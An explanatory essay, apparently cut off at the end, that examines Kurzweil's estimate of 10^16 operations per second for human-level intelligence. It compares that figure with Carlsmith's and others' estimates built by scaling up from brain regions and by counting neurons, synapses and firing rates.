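# How much computation human-level intelligence needs, and the figure of 10^16 operations per second

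## What the figure of 10^16 claims

An estimate of the brain's computing power is the number of elementary calculations per second a computer would need to perform to do what a human brain does. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on technology, put this number at 10^16 in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He meant that a computer of that speed, running the right programs, could carry out the functions of every region of the brain. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he wrote that about ten quadrillion calculations a second would provide "a functional equivalent to all the regions of the brain".

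### Neurons, spikes and operations

The number 10^16 is a 1 followed by sixteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^19 is three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand, above 10^16. Nearly every figure in this subject is an order-of-magnitude estimate, meant to get the number of zeros right with little concern for the digit in front of them.

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its branching dendrites receive signals from other cells, and a long fibre called the axon carries its own signal away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and raise or lower the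 receiving cell's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of this effect with one number per synapse, the synaptic weight, which changes as the brain learns.

This basic account is incomplete. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) also lists chemicals that diffuse through whole groups of cells, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and signalling by glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Counting only spikes and synapses means assuming that these other processes add little to the total.

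The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nearly 10^11. The number comes from four male brains whose cells Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group counted in 2009. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, showed that such a small sample leaves the true average uncertain. The sample mean of 86.1 billion and standard deviation of 8.1 billion give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group later used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women, and Goriely calculated that the corresponding average is between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends the figure of 86 billion. The disagreement hardly matters for a computing estimate, since 99 billion is only 1.6 times 61 billion.

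Synapses are harder to count. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, while a commonly quoted range is 10^14 to 10^15. Part of the difficulty is avoiding double counting. Multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each gives 7 × 10^14, but every synapse joins two neurons and is counted twice if it is credited to both. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a paper on the storage needed for a full record of the brain's synapses, halves the product for this reason. For comparison, the fruit fly brain that an international consortium has mapped completely contains 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Scientific American's *The brain, solved*. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

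In a computer, an operation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. Kurzweil counted "calculations per second", but the usual measure of computer speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The two units are not identical, but Carlsmith treats one calculation as roughly one FLOP when he converts an older estimate, and the difference matters little at this level of precision. FLOP without the "/s" is a total number of operations, so a machine that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

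A speed in FLOP/s doesn't measure how much data a machine can store or how fast it can move that data. Carlsmith assumes both are ample, so he warns that readers can't tell directly from his figures which actual computer would match a brain.

### Three things an estimate can aim at

An estimate may cover the computation needed to perform human tasks by any method, whether or not it resembles the brain's. Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing, within an hour, code that solves it, or reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as an average referee's. His definition leaves out consciousness and personal identity, and for tasks that also need a body, he counts only the brain's share of the work.

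A more demanding aim is to reproduce what each region of the brain does. In what Kurzweil called functional simulation, a program receives the same signals as a region and returns the results that the region would return, without imitating its individual cells. He compared it to devices then being tested to replace part of the pancreas, which measure glucose and release insulin but do not model each islet cell. Kurzweil gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second for functional simulation. His estimates, which he scaled up from single regions, were 10^14 to 10^15. He chose 10^16 to be more cautious, because the study of how brain regions work was at an early stage, so the figure is 10 to 100 times his estimates. He thought this much computation was enough for human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence.

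The third aim is to copy a particular person, including their knowledge, skills and personality. Kurzweil thought this might require simulating individual neurons and even parts of neurons. He estimated that it would take 10^19 operations per second, by counting connections and the calculations each would need.

A faithful copy of someone's brain would reproduce the functions of its regions, and a machine with all those functions could perform the tasks once it had learned what a person learns. A computer fast enough for the copy is therefore fast enough for the other two aims, but a computer fast enough for a less demanding aim may be too slow for a more demanding one. Kurzweil gave no separate figure for human tasks, and Carlsmith finds it not entirely clear whether he and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made similar estimates, had that aim in mind. Kurzweil's phrase "regions of the brain"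 suggests functional simulation, but he used the number to argue that machines would match human intelligence, which requires only the tasks. Anyone who quotes 10^16 as the computation needed for human-level intelligence is also applying what seems to be an estimate for functional simulation to the tasks.

Carlsmith distinguishes between how much computation the tasks need in principle and how much they need in a system that some real training process or engineering effort could produce. The second amount could be larger, because people might never find the most efficient program.

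### Enough computation, and the least that would do

Kurzweil claims that 10^16 operations per second is enough, not that a machine needs that many. Carlsmith explains the difference with an analogy that compares the brain to an old brick bridge. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and knows of only one such bridge, which contains 100,000 bricks. They can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that 60,000 would be too few, because the old bridge is one design among many and its builders may have been wasteful.

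Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is required. He does not directly estimate the minimum. He reports that the computer scientist Paul Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the greatest possible efficiency and use most of the brain's resources. If so, facts about the brain would be evidence about the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the suggestion.

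Some published work treats an estimate of how much computation is enough as an estimate of how much is needed. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP over a year, and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the ground that the brain is highly efficient. It uses the result, 10^24 FLOP a year (about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s), as the minimum computation for running an AI system on the hardest tasks. *GATE* allows two orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way, and a model of this kind needs some number there. But the number is a minimum only if no program will do the hardest tasks with less computation, and Carlsmith's estimate does not establish that.

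All these figures also apply only to a computer running the right software. A computer could perform 10^16 operations a second sorting payroll records without being intelligent. Kurzweil agreed, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him: "The hardware computational capacity is necessary but not sufficient." He considered the organisation and content of the computation even more critical, and expected to get them by studying the brain.

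Kurzweil's 10^16 is a speed for running a finished program, so it also leaves out the work of making that program. In machine learning, engineers produce a program by training it, which means running it over and over on examples while adjusting it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

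Kurzweil's word "necessary" needs more care than his "not sufficient". A speed is necessary for some purpose only if no slower speed would be enough, and Kurzweil did not try to show that. He argued the other way when he compared the brain with the physical limits of computing, proposing that when two methods achieve the same result, the one that uses more computation should be credited with only as much as the other uses. On that principle he rated the brain at 10^16 and set aside his own figure of 10^19. By the same principle, the rating would fall to 10^13 if somebody wrote programs that together did the work of every brain region with 10^13 calculations per second. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge, Kurzweil again called the hardware a necessary condition and added that reverse-engineering the brain was not the only route to human-level AI. A program developed by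 another route could need less computation, or more.

Hardware is still necessary in weaker senses. Every program needs some hardware, and there is presumably a minimum speed below which no program could keep up with a person, though nobody knows what it is. A given program also needs a certain speed to keep pace. If it performs 10^16 operations for each second of human thought, a machine running at 10^15 operations per second will take ten seconds over the same thought, but it will still arrive at the answer. The practical sense is probably closest to what Kurzweil meant. Until someone has a better program, the programs people do have determine how much hardware they must buy. Carlsmith mentions picturing this as curves, each joining the combinations of hardware and software that give equal performance. Better software moves a system to a point on the curve with less hardware, and 10^16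 operations per second corresponds to at most one point on it.

### Why a brain has no operation count of its own

Engineers design a processor to execute a fixed list of instructions, so anyone with the design can count how many it executes in a second. A neuron has no such list, and its voltages, ion flows and chemical concentrations change continuously, with no boundary between one operation and the next. To count operations, someone must first write equations for the neuron, decide what to leave out, and choose how often a computer should recalculate the result, and the resulting count applies to those equations. Carlsmith therefore assumes only that a computer performing enough floating-point operations could do the brain's tasks, which most scientists accept and some dispute. He does not assume that the brain itself performs anything like these operations.

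The estimate depends heavily on how the modeller represents a synapse. Suppose a synapse receives one spike per second. A modeller who thinks that only the spike's arrival matters will add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's total once per spike, which takes one operation per second. Another modeller, who wants to follow the synapse's state between spikes, may update it every millisecond, which takes at least a thousand operations per second. Over 10^14 synapses, the totals are 10^14 and at least 10^17 operations per second.

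The gap grows much wider with finer detail. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain's parts and connections closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives their requirements for a human brain as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the top of the roadmap's scale as 10^43, for a simulation that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The spread comes from the choice of what to represent, and almost none of it comes from uncertainty about the number of neurons or synapses.

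Researchers who need a single number therefore settle on one by convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing capacity of whole civilisations, adopts 10^16 FLOP/s as its "brain-equivalent", based on estimates that count synaptic events. It puts the literature's range at 10^15 to 10^17, because the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer", and it explicitly does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind. Kurzweil's 10^16 rests on a different model, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker support than it looks.

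Kurzweil's model was a collection of programs, each doing the job of one brain region. He believed that the brain had several hundred regions, and he told Forbes that researchers had models and simulations of a few dozen in 2005. The figure was therefore an estimate of the computing speed needed to run software that was still mostly unwritten.

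## Estimating from a brain region whose function has been copied

Kurzweil reached his figure by region scaling, a method that starts from one part of the brain and multiplies up to the whole. Pick a region whose job a program can already do, and find out how many operations per second the program needs. Then decide how many times larger the whole brain is than the region, and multiply:

whole brain's computation = region's computation × (size of brain ÷ size of region)

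"Size" can mean weight, volume, number of neurons or number of synapses. In each case, the formula assumes that the program does everything the region does, and that the rest of the brain needs as much computation per gram, or per neuron, as the region. Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method.

### Kurzweil's three cases

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells, the photoreceptors, pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to the ganglion cells, whose million or so axons form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated each axon as reporting on one small patch of the image, where it signals an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second.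 The total is therefore

1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

Kurzweil used this result. He counted only the fifth of the retina's thickness that processes images, estimated that its neurons weigh 0.02 grams, and calculated that the brain is about 75,000 times heavier. Multiplying 10^9 by 75,000 gives 7.5 × 10^13, which he rounded to 10^14.

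Kurzweil's second case was hearing. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had written programs that reproduce parts of the human auditory system, including how it separates one speaker's voice from other sounds. People do this partly by locating each sound, using cues such as the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil put the regions responsible at at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so he multiplied by 1,000 and again got about 10^14 calculations per second.

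The third case was the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and form skills. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated a piece of it containing 10^4 neurons, using about 10^8 calculations per second. That is 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, so 10^11 neurons at the same rate would need 10^15.

Kurzweil's 10^16 therefore includes a safety margin of a hundred times over the estimates from the retina and hearing, but only ten times over the estimate from the cerebellum, so the likely size of the errors in each step matters a good deal.

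### What the programs leave out

Moravec's 100 instructions cover detecting an edge or a movement, but the retina does more than that. According to Carlsmith, neuroscientists have found that it can also anticipate the path of a moving object, signal that an expected flash did not arrive, adapt to different levels of light, and suppress vision during the eye's rapid jumps. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, puts the number of ganglion cell types at about 40, each with its own circuit leading back to the photoreceptors. Some fire when a textured object moves differently from its background, but not when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. Others respond more strongly to an approaching surface than to a receding one.

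Moravec had already counted all the million fibres of the optic nerve, and the 40 types share those fibres, so multiplying his figure by 40 would be a mistake. It is uncertain whether 100 instructions, repeated ten times a second, are enough for each fibre.

Meister's own answer to how the retina works is fairly encouraging for Moravec. He argues that one simple model, with different settings, accounts for most of the known behaviour of ganglion cells. It begins with the bipolar cells, which connect photoreceptors to ganglion cells. Each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the light falling on a small area over a short stretch of time:

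B_i(x, t) = ∫ K_i(x′ − x, t′ − t) S(x′, t′) dx′ dt′

Here S is the light at each place and moment, and K_i contains the weights for bipolar cells of type i. Each bipolar cell's output then passes through a simple rule, N, which typically lets positive signals through and blocks negative ones. Finally, a ganglion cell of type j adds up the results, with weights w:

G_j(x, t) = Σ_i Σ_x′ w_ji(x′ − x) N_ji(B_i(x′, t))

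Without the rule N, a ganglion cell in the model could signal only a weighted average of the light, and no choice of weights would let it respond to a fine texture whose bright and dark parts cancel out. Some abilities, such as telling an object's motion from the background's, need another term for amacrine cells, which carry signals sideways and mostly inhibit their neighbours. The arithmetic is still multiplying, adding and applying a simple rule, as in a computer vision program, so the functions that Moravec left out may need only more operations of the same kind. But Meister does not count the operations, so his model does not show whether 100 are enough.

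The rate of ten images a second is also open to question. People cannot tell separate images apart above that rate, but Moravec acknowledged, as Carlsmith notes, that they can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Merkle made a similar estimate in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), assuming that each ganglion cell's computation takes about 100 additions, 100 times a second. With a million fibres, that makes 10^10 operations per second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure.

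The estimate from hearing could be too low or too high. Watts's 10^11 covers locating sounds, and if the neurons that do this also do other work, a program for everything they do would need more computation. But Kurzweil put their share at *no less than* 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. If it is 1 per cent, the scaling factor falls from 1,000 to 100 and the estimate for the brain falls to 10^13.

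The broader auditory model had at least passed some tests. In a talk on reverse-engineering the brain, Kurzweil (2007) said that a simulation of 12 auditory regions gave results similar to people's on the same listening tests, though he added that this did not prove the simulation perfect. He made a similar claim for a cerebellum simulation that researchers had tested on skill formation. It had far fewer neurons than the real cerebellum, but he thought it could easily be scaled up because the cerebellum repeats one small module of four neuron types about ten billion times.

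A Japanese group has since built a human-scale model of the cerebellum, which offers a check on the computation needed per neuron. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a platform for simulating the whole human brain, reports that the model had 68 billion neurons and used all 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the machine's speed was 11.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Running the same program in real time would take a machine 578 times as fast, or about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is roughly 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 10^4 in the Texas simulation.

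This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. It assumes that the program used every operation the K computer could have performed, but Carlsmith reports that memory and data movement often slow such simulations more than arithmetic does. The two programs may also have represented their neurons in different detail. Still, the gap is four orders of magnitude, so a full-size model could need much more computation than the Texas figure, and a tenfold margin would cover only a small part of that gap.

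### Weight, neurons or synapses

If 10^9 operations per second is enough for the retina, the whole-brain estimate depends entirely on the scaling factor. Moravec scaled by volume and took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Merkle scaled by neuron count. He assumed about 10^8 neurons in the retina and between 10^10 and 10^12 in the brain, which gives a factor of 100 to 10,000. With the later count of 86 billion neurons in the brain, the factor is 860. Carlsmith also tried scaling by synapse count, for which he put the factor at 100,000 to a million.

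| Retina (operations per second) | Scaling factor | Whole brain (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9, from Moravec | 100,000, by volume | 10^14 |
| 10^9 | 75,000, by weight (Kurzweil) | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| 10^9 | 100 to 10,000, by neurons (Merkle) | 10^11 to 10^13 |
| 10^9 | 860, by neurons (86 billion in the brain) | 9 × 10^11 |
| 10^9 | 100,000 to 1,000,000, by synapses (Carlsmith) | 10^14 to 10^15 |
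| 10^10, from Merkle | 100 to 10,000, by neurons | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| 10^10 | 100,000, by volume | 10^15 |

Estimates for the whole brain based on the same piece of tissue range from 10^11 to 10^15 operations per second, even without any dispute over the 100 operations per detection. The weight of the retina is also uncertain. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 0.4 grams by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, 20 times Kurzweil's 0.02 grams. Part of the difference may arise because Kurzweil counted only the image-processing layers. Scaling by the heavier weight gives about 4 × 10^12 operations per second.

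Moravec preferred volume to neuron count because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. He argued that evolution can make neurons smaller and more numerous without using more energy or materials in total. On this view, a larger neuron elsewhere in the brain should do more computation than a retinal one. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, replied that volumes are not comparable between tissues with different structures and constraints, and he preferred to count neurons.

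This disagreement matters because scaling by volume implies that an average neuron in the brain does a hundred times as much computation as one in the retina. Dividing 10^9 instructions per second among the retina's 10^8 neurons gives ten each, while dividing 10^14 among the brain's 10^11 neurons gives 1,000 each. Moravec thought that even 1,000 instructions per second would probably be too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

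The cerebellum is another densely packed tissue. Carlsmith gives it about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 per cent of its mass. Most of these neurons are granule cells, which have few synapses, and *Digital Twin Brain* puts the average for the cerebellum at 85 synapses per neuron. The Texas simulation's 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, multiplied by the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons, gives 7 × 10^14 for the cerebellum alone. Scaling from there to the whole brain produces these results:

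- By neurons, the brain is 1.25 times the size of the cerebellum, which gives 9 × 10^14.
- By mass, it is about ten times the size, which gives 7 × 10^15.
- By synapses, it is 30 to 55 times the size, if one uses AI Impacts' count for the brain of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. That gives 2 to 4 × 10^16.

Scaling by neurons, as Kurzweil did, therefore gives the lowest of the three estimates. Scaling by mass uses up most of his safety margin, and scaling by synapses uses up all of it.

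There is no general rule for choosing between these measures, because each is a proxy for how much useful computation a piece of tissue does. If a neuron's work is mainly to combine the signals it receives, then a neuron with thousands of synapses should need more operations than one with 85, and neuron counts will understate how much computation the rest of the brain does. I don't think we can be confident of this, however, because a functional simulation need not represent synapses at all.

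### How much the agreement is worth

Kurzweil argued that the similar answers from different regions corroborated the method and showed that the estimates were in the right range. This would be a good argument if he had used the same measure of size in all three cases, but he scaled the retina by weight, and hearing and the cerebellum by number of neurons. Using the same measure for all three changes the comparison.

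| Region | Operations per second | Neurons | Operations per second per neuron | Kurzweil's whole-brain estimate | Estimate by neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 | 10^8 | 10 | 10^14 | 10^12 |
| Sound location | 10^11 | 10^8 | 1,000 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Piece of cerebellum | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10,000 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

Scaling by neurons assumes that the computation per neuron is about the same everywhere. In these three cases it differs by a factor of a thousand, and so do the resulting estimates. Leaving out the photoreceptors, as Kurzweil did when he weighed the retina, would narrow the gap somewhat, since they make up much of the retina's cells. Scaling by weight brings the estimates closer together, but those from the retina and the cerebellum still differ by a factor of about a hundred. The published estimates lie within a factor of ten of each other partly because they use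 different measures of size.

The three estimates are partly independent. Different people wrote the programs, for different functions, so a mistake about edge detection would not carry over to the cerebellum. But all three estimates assume that language, planning and reasoning need about as much computation per unit of brain as seeing, hearing and moving do, and none of them tests this. If that assumption is wrong, all three are wrong in the same direction, so the error would not show up as disagreement between them.

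The choice of regions adds to this worry, because researchers can copy only what they understand. Meister explains that they understand the retina much better than most of the nervous system because it is self-contained, with clear inputs and outputs. It also keeps most of its functions in a dish, where an experimenter can stimulate every input cell with patterned light. Regions that are this easy to study may well be unusual. Carlsmith notes that the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and that its circuits have fewer connections and fewer feedback loops.

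Not all of these differences mean that the rest of the brain needs more computation. Moravec suggested that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision is so important. Several retina specialists Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. According to Meister's article, the retina has over 100 cell types and uses most of the known neurotransmitters, so it is not a simple circuit.

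Two apparent confirmations of the retina estimate add little support. Merkle observed that his range of 10^12 to 10^14 agreed well with Moravec's earlier work, but he had used the same method on the same tissue, with the same figure of 100 operations for each result. Moravec's own cross-check was Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He equated its chess processing speed to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second on a general-purpose computer. This was one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with that efficiency. But he did not measure the efficiency, and if the brain were equivalent to 10^16 instructions per second, an efficiency of about 1 in 3,000 would fit the match equally well.

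### Neural-network models of the retina

Carlsmith updated the retina estimate using a different kind of program, the artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple rule to the sum. Researchers have trained these networks to predict how real retinal ganglion cells fire in response to natural images or films.

One of these, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), has three layers and predicts the responses of salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, while the retina's own reliability was about 0.8. It needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second. Most of that computation happens in the first layer, which processes the image, and the network can use the result for many cells. Predicting 2,500 cells would therefore take only slightly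 more, 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s.

The other, by Batty and colleagues (2017), captures around 80 per cent of the explainable variation in the firing of primate cells. Carlsmith estimated that it uses about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. He was unsure how many cells could share this computation, so he assumed that each needs its own network. On that assumption, the whole retina needs 10^14 FLOP/s.

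These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. Scaling them up by factors of 1,000 to a million, based on neurons, mass, energy use and synapses, gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Kurzweil's figure, including its safety margin, is at the bottom of that range.

The result could still be too low, because the networks work on small black-and-white images (no more than 50 pixels on a side), were trained on a narrow set of scenes, and do not reproduce the retina's adaptation to changing light. It could also be far too high, and Carlsmith treats it as only weak evidence for the larger numbers. The result depends heavily on how many cells share the network's first layer. In a typical experiment, with 5 to 15 cells, the salamander network uses about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, and scaling that up to the whole retina would give 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Researchers also chose the size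 of these networks to get good predictions and did not show that smaller ones would fail.

Carlsmith's comparison with an ordinary vision program strengthens the suspicion that the salamander network wastes computation. EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies photographs, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten colour images of 224 by 224 pixels each second. It receives 60 times as many numbers per image as the salamander network and uses half the computation. To identify an object, it must also do some of the retina's work, such as finding edges.

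Part of the gap arises because Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and movement, while the neural networks predict the firing of individual cells, including details that the rest of the brain may ignore. A functional simulation needs the right output signals, but nobody knows how exact they have to be.

Work from 2025 has clarified this question but not answered it. Meister thinks that his simple model explains most phenomena of interest, and he advises neuroscientists who study other circuits to begin with equally simple neurons. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review of models of the retina, also reports that two layers often work well, for instance for flashed still images. But for natural scenes that change over time, it reports that at least three layers seem necessary and that deep neural networks are currently the most successful models. These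 positions are compatible if a small model can explain each of the retina's abilities but predicting its exact response to a film requires a larger one. Moravec's 10^9 would then be closer to the computation needed for the abilities, and the networks' 10^13 to 10^14 would be closer to an upper estimate for the exact response.

### The visual cortex

The visual cortex, the part of the brain's folded outer layer that handles vision, resembles the rest of the brain more than the retina does. It also has similarities to neural networks trained to recognise objects. Units in a network's early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as do many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Researchers can also use the activity inside such networks to predict the firing of cells in monkeys. In one study that Carlsmith describes, they predicted about half of the explainable variation in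 V1.

Carlsmith begins his own estimate with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its first five guesses include the right category about 95 per cent of the time, which is roughly what a person achieves. People can recognise about ten images a second, and running the network at that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. He puts the visual cortex at 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex did nothing but recognise objects, and the network did this as well as a person, scaling up by the number of neurons would give only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

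Neither condition holds, so the estimate needs two more numbers. One is the share of its capacity that the visual cortex spends on this kind of recognition, and the other is how much more computation a network would need to match people fully. The formula becomes

whole brain = 10^10 × (extra computation needed) ÷ (share of neurons × share of capacity).

If the cortex spends 1 per cent of its capacity on the task and matching people takes ten times the computation, the brain needs 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. If the figures are instead 0.1 per cent and a hundred times, it needs 10^16 to 10^17. These values are only illustrative, and it is hard to say what measurement would replace them.

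Current neuroscience suggests that the share could be small. A mouse's movements affect the same V1 neurons that respond to images. V1 also responds differently to identical scenes depending on where the mouse thinks it is in a maze. When Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded from 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, the image accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. Several experts told Carlsmith that the traditional picture, in which each area of the brain has its own specialised job, is inaccurate. If they are right, region scaling has a problem at its first step, because there may be no piece of cortex whose whole job is one that a program can copy.

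The amount of extra computation is just as uncertain. A person can probably tell apart more than 10,000 kinds of object, including particular ones such as a favourite mug, and sees them as things in three-dimensional space to reach for or avoid. But in an early comparison by Geirhos and colleagues (2018), networks beat people by more than five percentage points at naming objects shown for a fifth of a second, as long as the images resembled those in the networks' training. Some of a network's failures may also require better training rather than extra computation.

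The retina and the visual cortex are both poor starting points for estimating the whole brain's computation. Researchers know fairly well what the retina does but have less reason to think the rest of the brain is like it. The visual cortex is more typical, but its function is much harder to define. Carlsmith gives both less weight than estimates built up from neurons and synapses. He uses the visual cortex mainly as weak evidence that his range from those estimates, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, is not much too low. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his preferred figure of 10^15 FLOP/s as its human benchmark for counting possible digital minds. That figure is based more on counting the brain's parts than on copying any of its regions.

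## Estimating by counting neurons, synapses and their parts

Region scaling needs a program that already does some region's job, and for most of the cortex nobody can say exactly what the job is. Component counting avoids this difficulty. It treats the brain as a huge number of similar parts, and multiplies the number of parts by how active they are and by the operations a computer needs to imitate them:

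operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × events per second at each synapse × operations per event

An event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method because it starts from the brain's mechanisms and does not require knowing what each circuit is for. But someone still has to decide which mechanisms matter, and the last factor reflects most of that decision.

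### Kurzweil's two totals

Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, took 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and allowed 200 computations per second at each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

He compared the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a specialised neural computer that could process 128 million connections per second. He estimated that the brain was about 150 million times faster.

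In 2005 he kept the same numbers of neurons and connections and explained the figure of 200. A neuron takes about five milliseconds to reset, so it can act at most 200 times a second. He rounded the total to 10^16 events per second, then added a factor missing from the older calculation. He estimated from models of single neurons that each event needs about 10^3 calculations, because dendrites respond nonlinearly. The effect of two signals arriving together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. This extra factor gives 10^19 calculations per second, his upper bound for copying a particular person. The 10^16 in this calculation is a count of events, and it matches his figure for functional simulation only by coincidence.

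Many other writers have made the same kind of calculation, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) collected several of them in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Robert Freitas (1996) multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes a second to get 10^14 bits per second. Dix (2005) used the same number of neurons, with 10,000 synapses each and 100 cycles a second, and got 10^16. Bostrom (1998) used 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations per second.

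Carlsmith found that estimates of this type run from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second and differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates people chose. They all use the same basic method, so ten of them are not much better evidence than one, because a flaw in the method would make them all wrong.

### How often neurons fire

Kurzweil's figure of 200 per second is close to a neuron's maximum firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 300 times a second, but Carlsmith reports that neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. The experts he consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10.

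Even those rates may be too high, because researchers are more likely to detect neurons that fire often. On one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that researchers miss them.

Estimating firing rates from energy use is one way to avoid this bias. Spikes use energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how many it can produce. Lennie (2003) estimated from the energy each spike uses that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose every assumption to make the energy per spike low, the average rose only to 0.94. He also calculated that 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

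Carlsmith gives these energy estimates the most weight and adopts a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, this gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. He adds that the highest synapse counts may be incompatible with the higher firing rates, since both use energy.

At 0.1 to 1 event per second, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections produce 10^13 to 10^14 events per second, which is 200 to 2,000 times fewer than his total of 2 × 10^16. If each event still needs 10^3 calculations, his upper bound falls from 10^19 calculations per second to between 10^16 and 10^17, or up to 10^18 if the brain has 10^15 synapses.

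A strict calculation would multiply each neuron's synapses by that neuron's own firing rate and add up the results. Multiplying the averages instead gives too low a total if the neurons with the most synapses also fire the most. Lennie's averages also describe the cortex, whereas most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have few synapses.

The figure of 200 per second suits a program that updates every connection every five milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived, because the amount of computation then doesn't depend on the firing rate.

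### What one event costs

For his low estimate, Carlsmith allows one operation per event, which adds the synaptic weight. The addition doesn't need to be very precise. One study he cites found that the strength of a synapse carries at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable values, and other estimates are lower. He guesses that 8 bits would be enough, compared with 32 in a standard floating-point number.

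His high estimate is 100 operations. This covers the 40 operations that Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed for the way a synapse's effect develops over about 20 milliseconds. The rest is a margin for whatever the simple picture leaves out.

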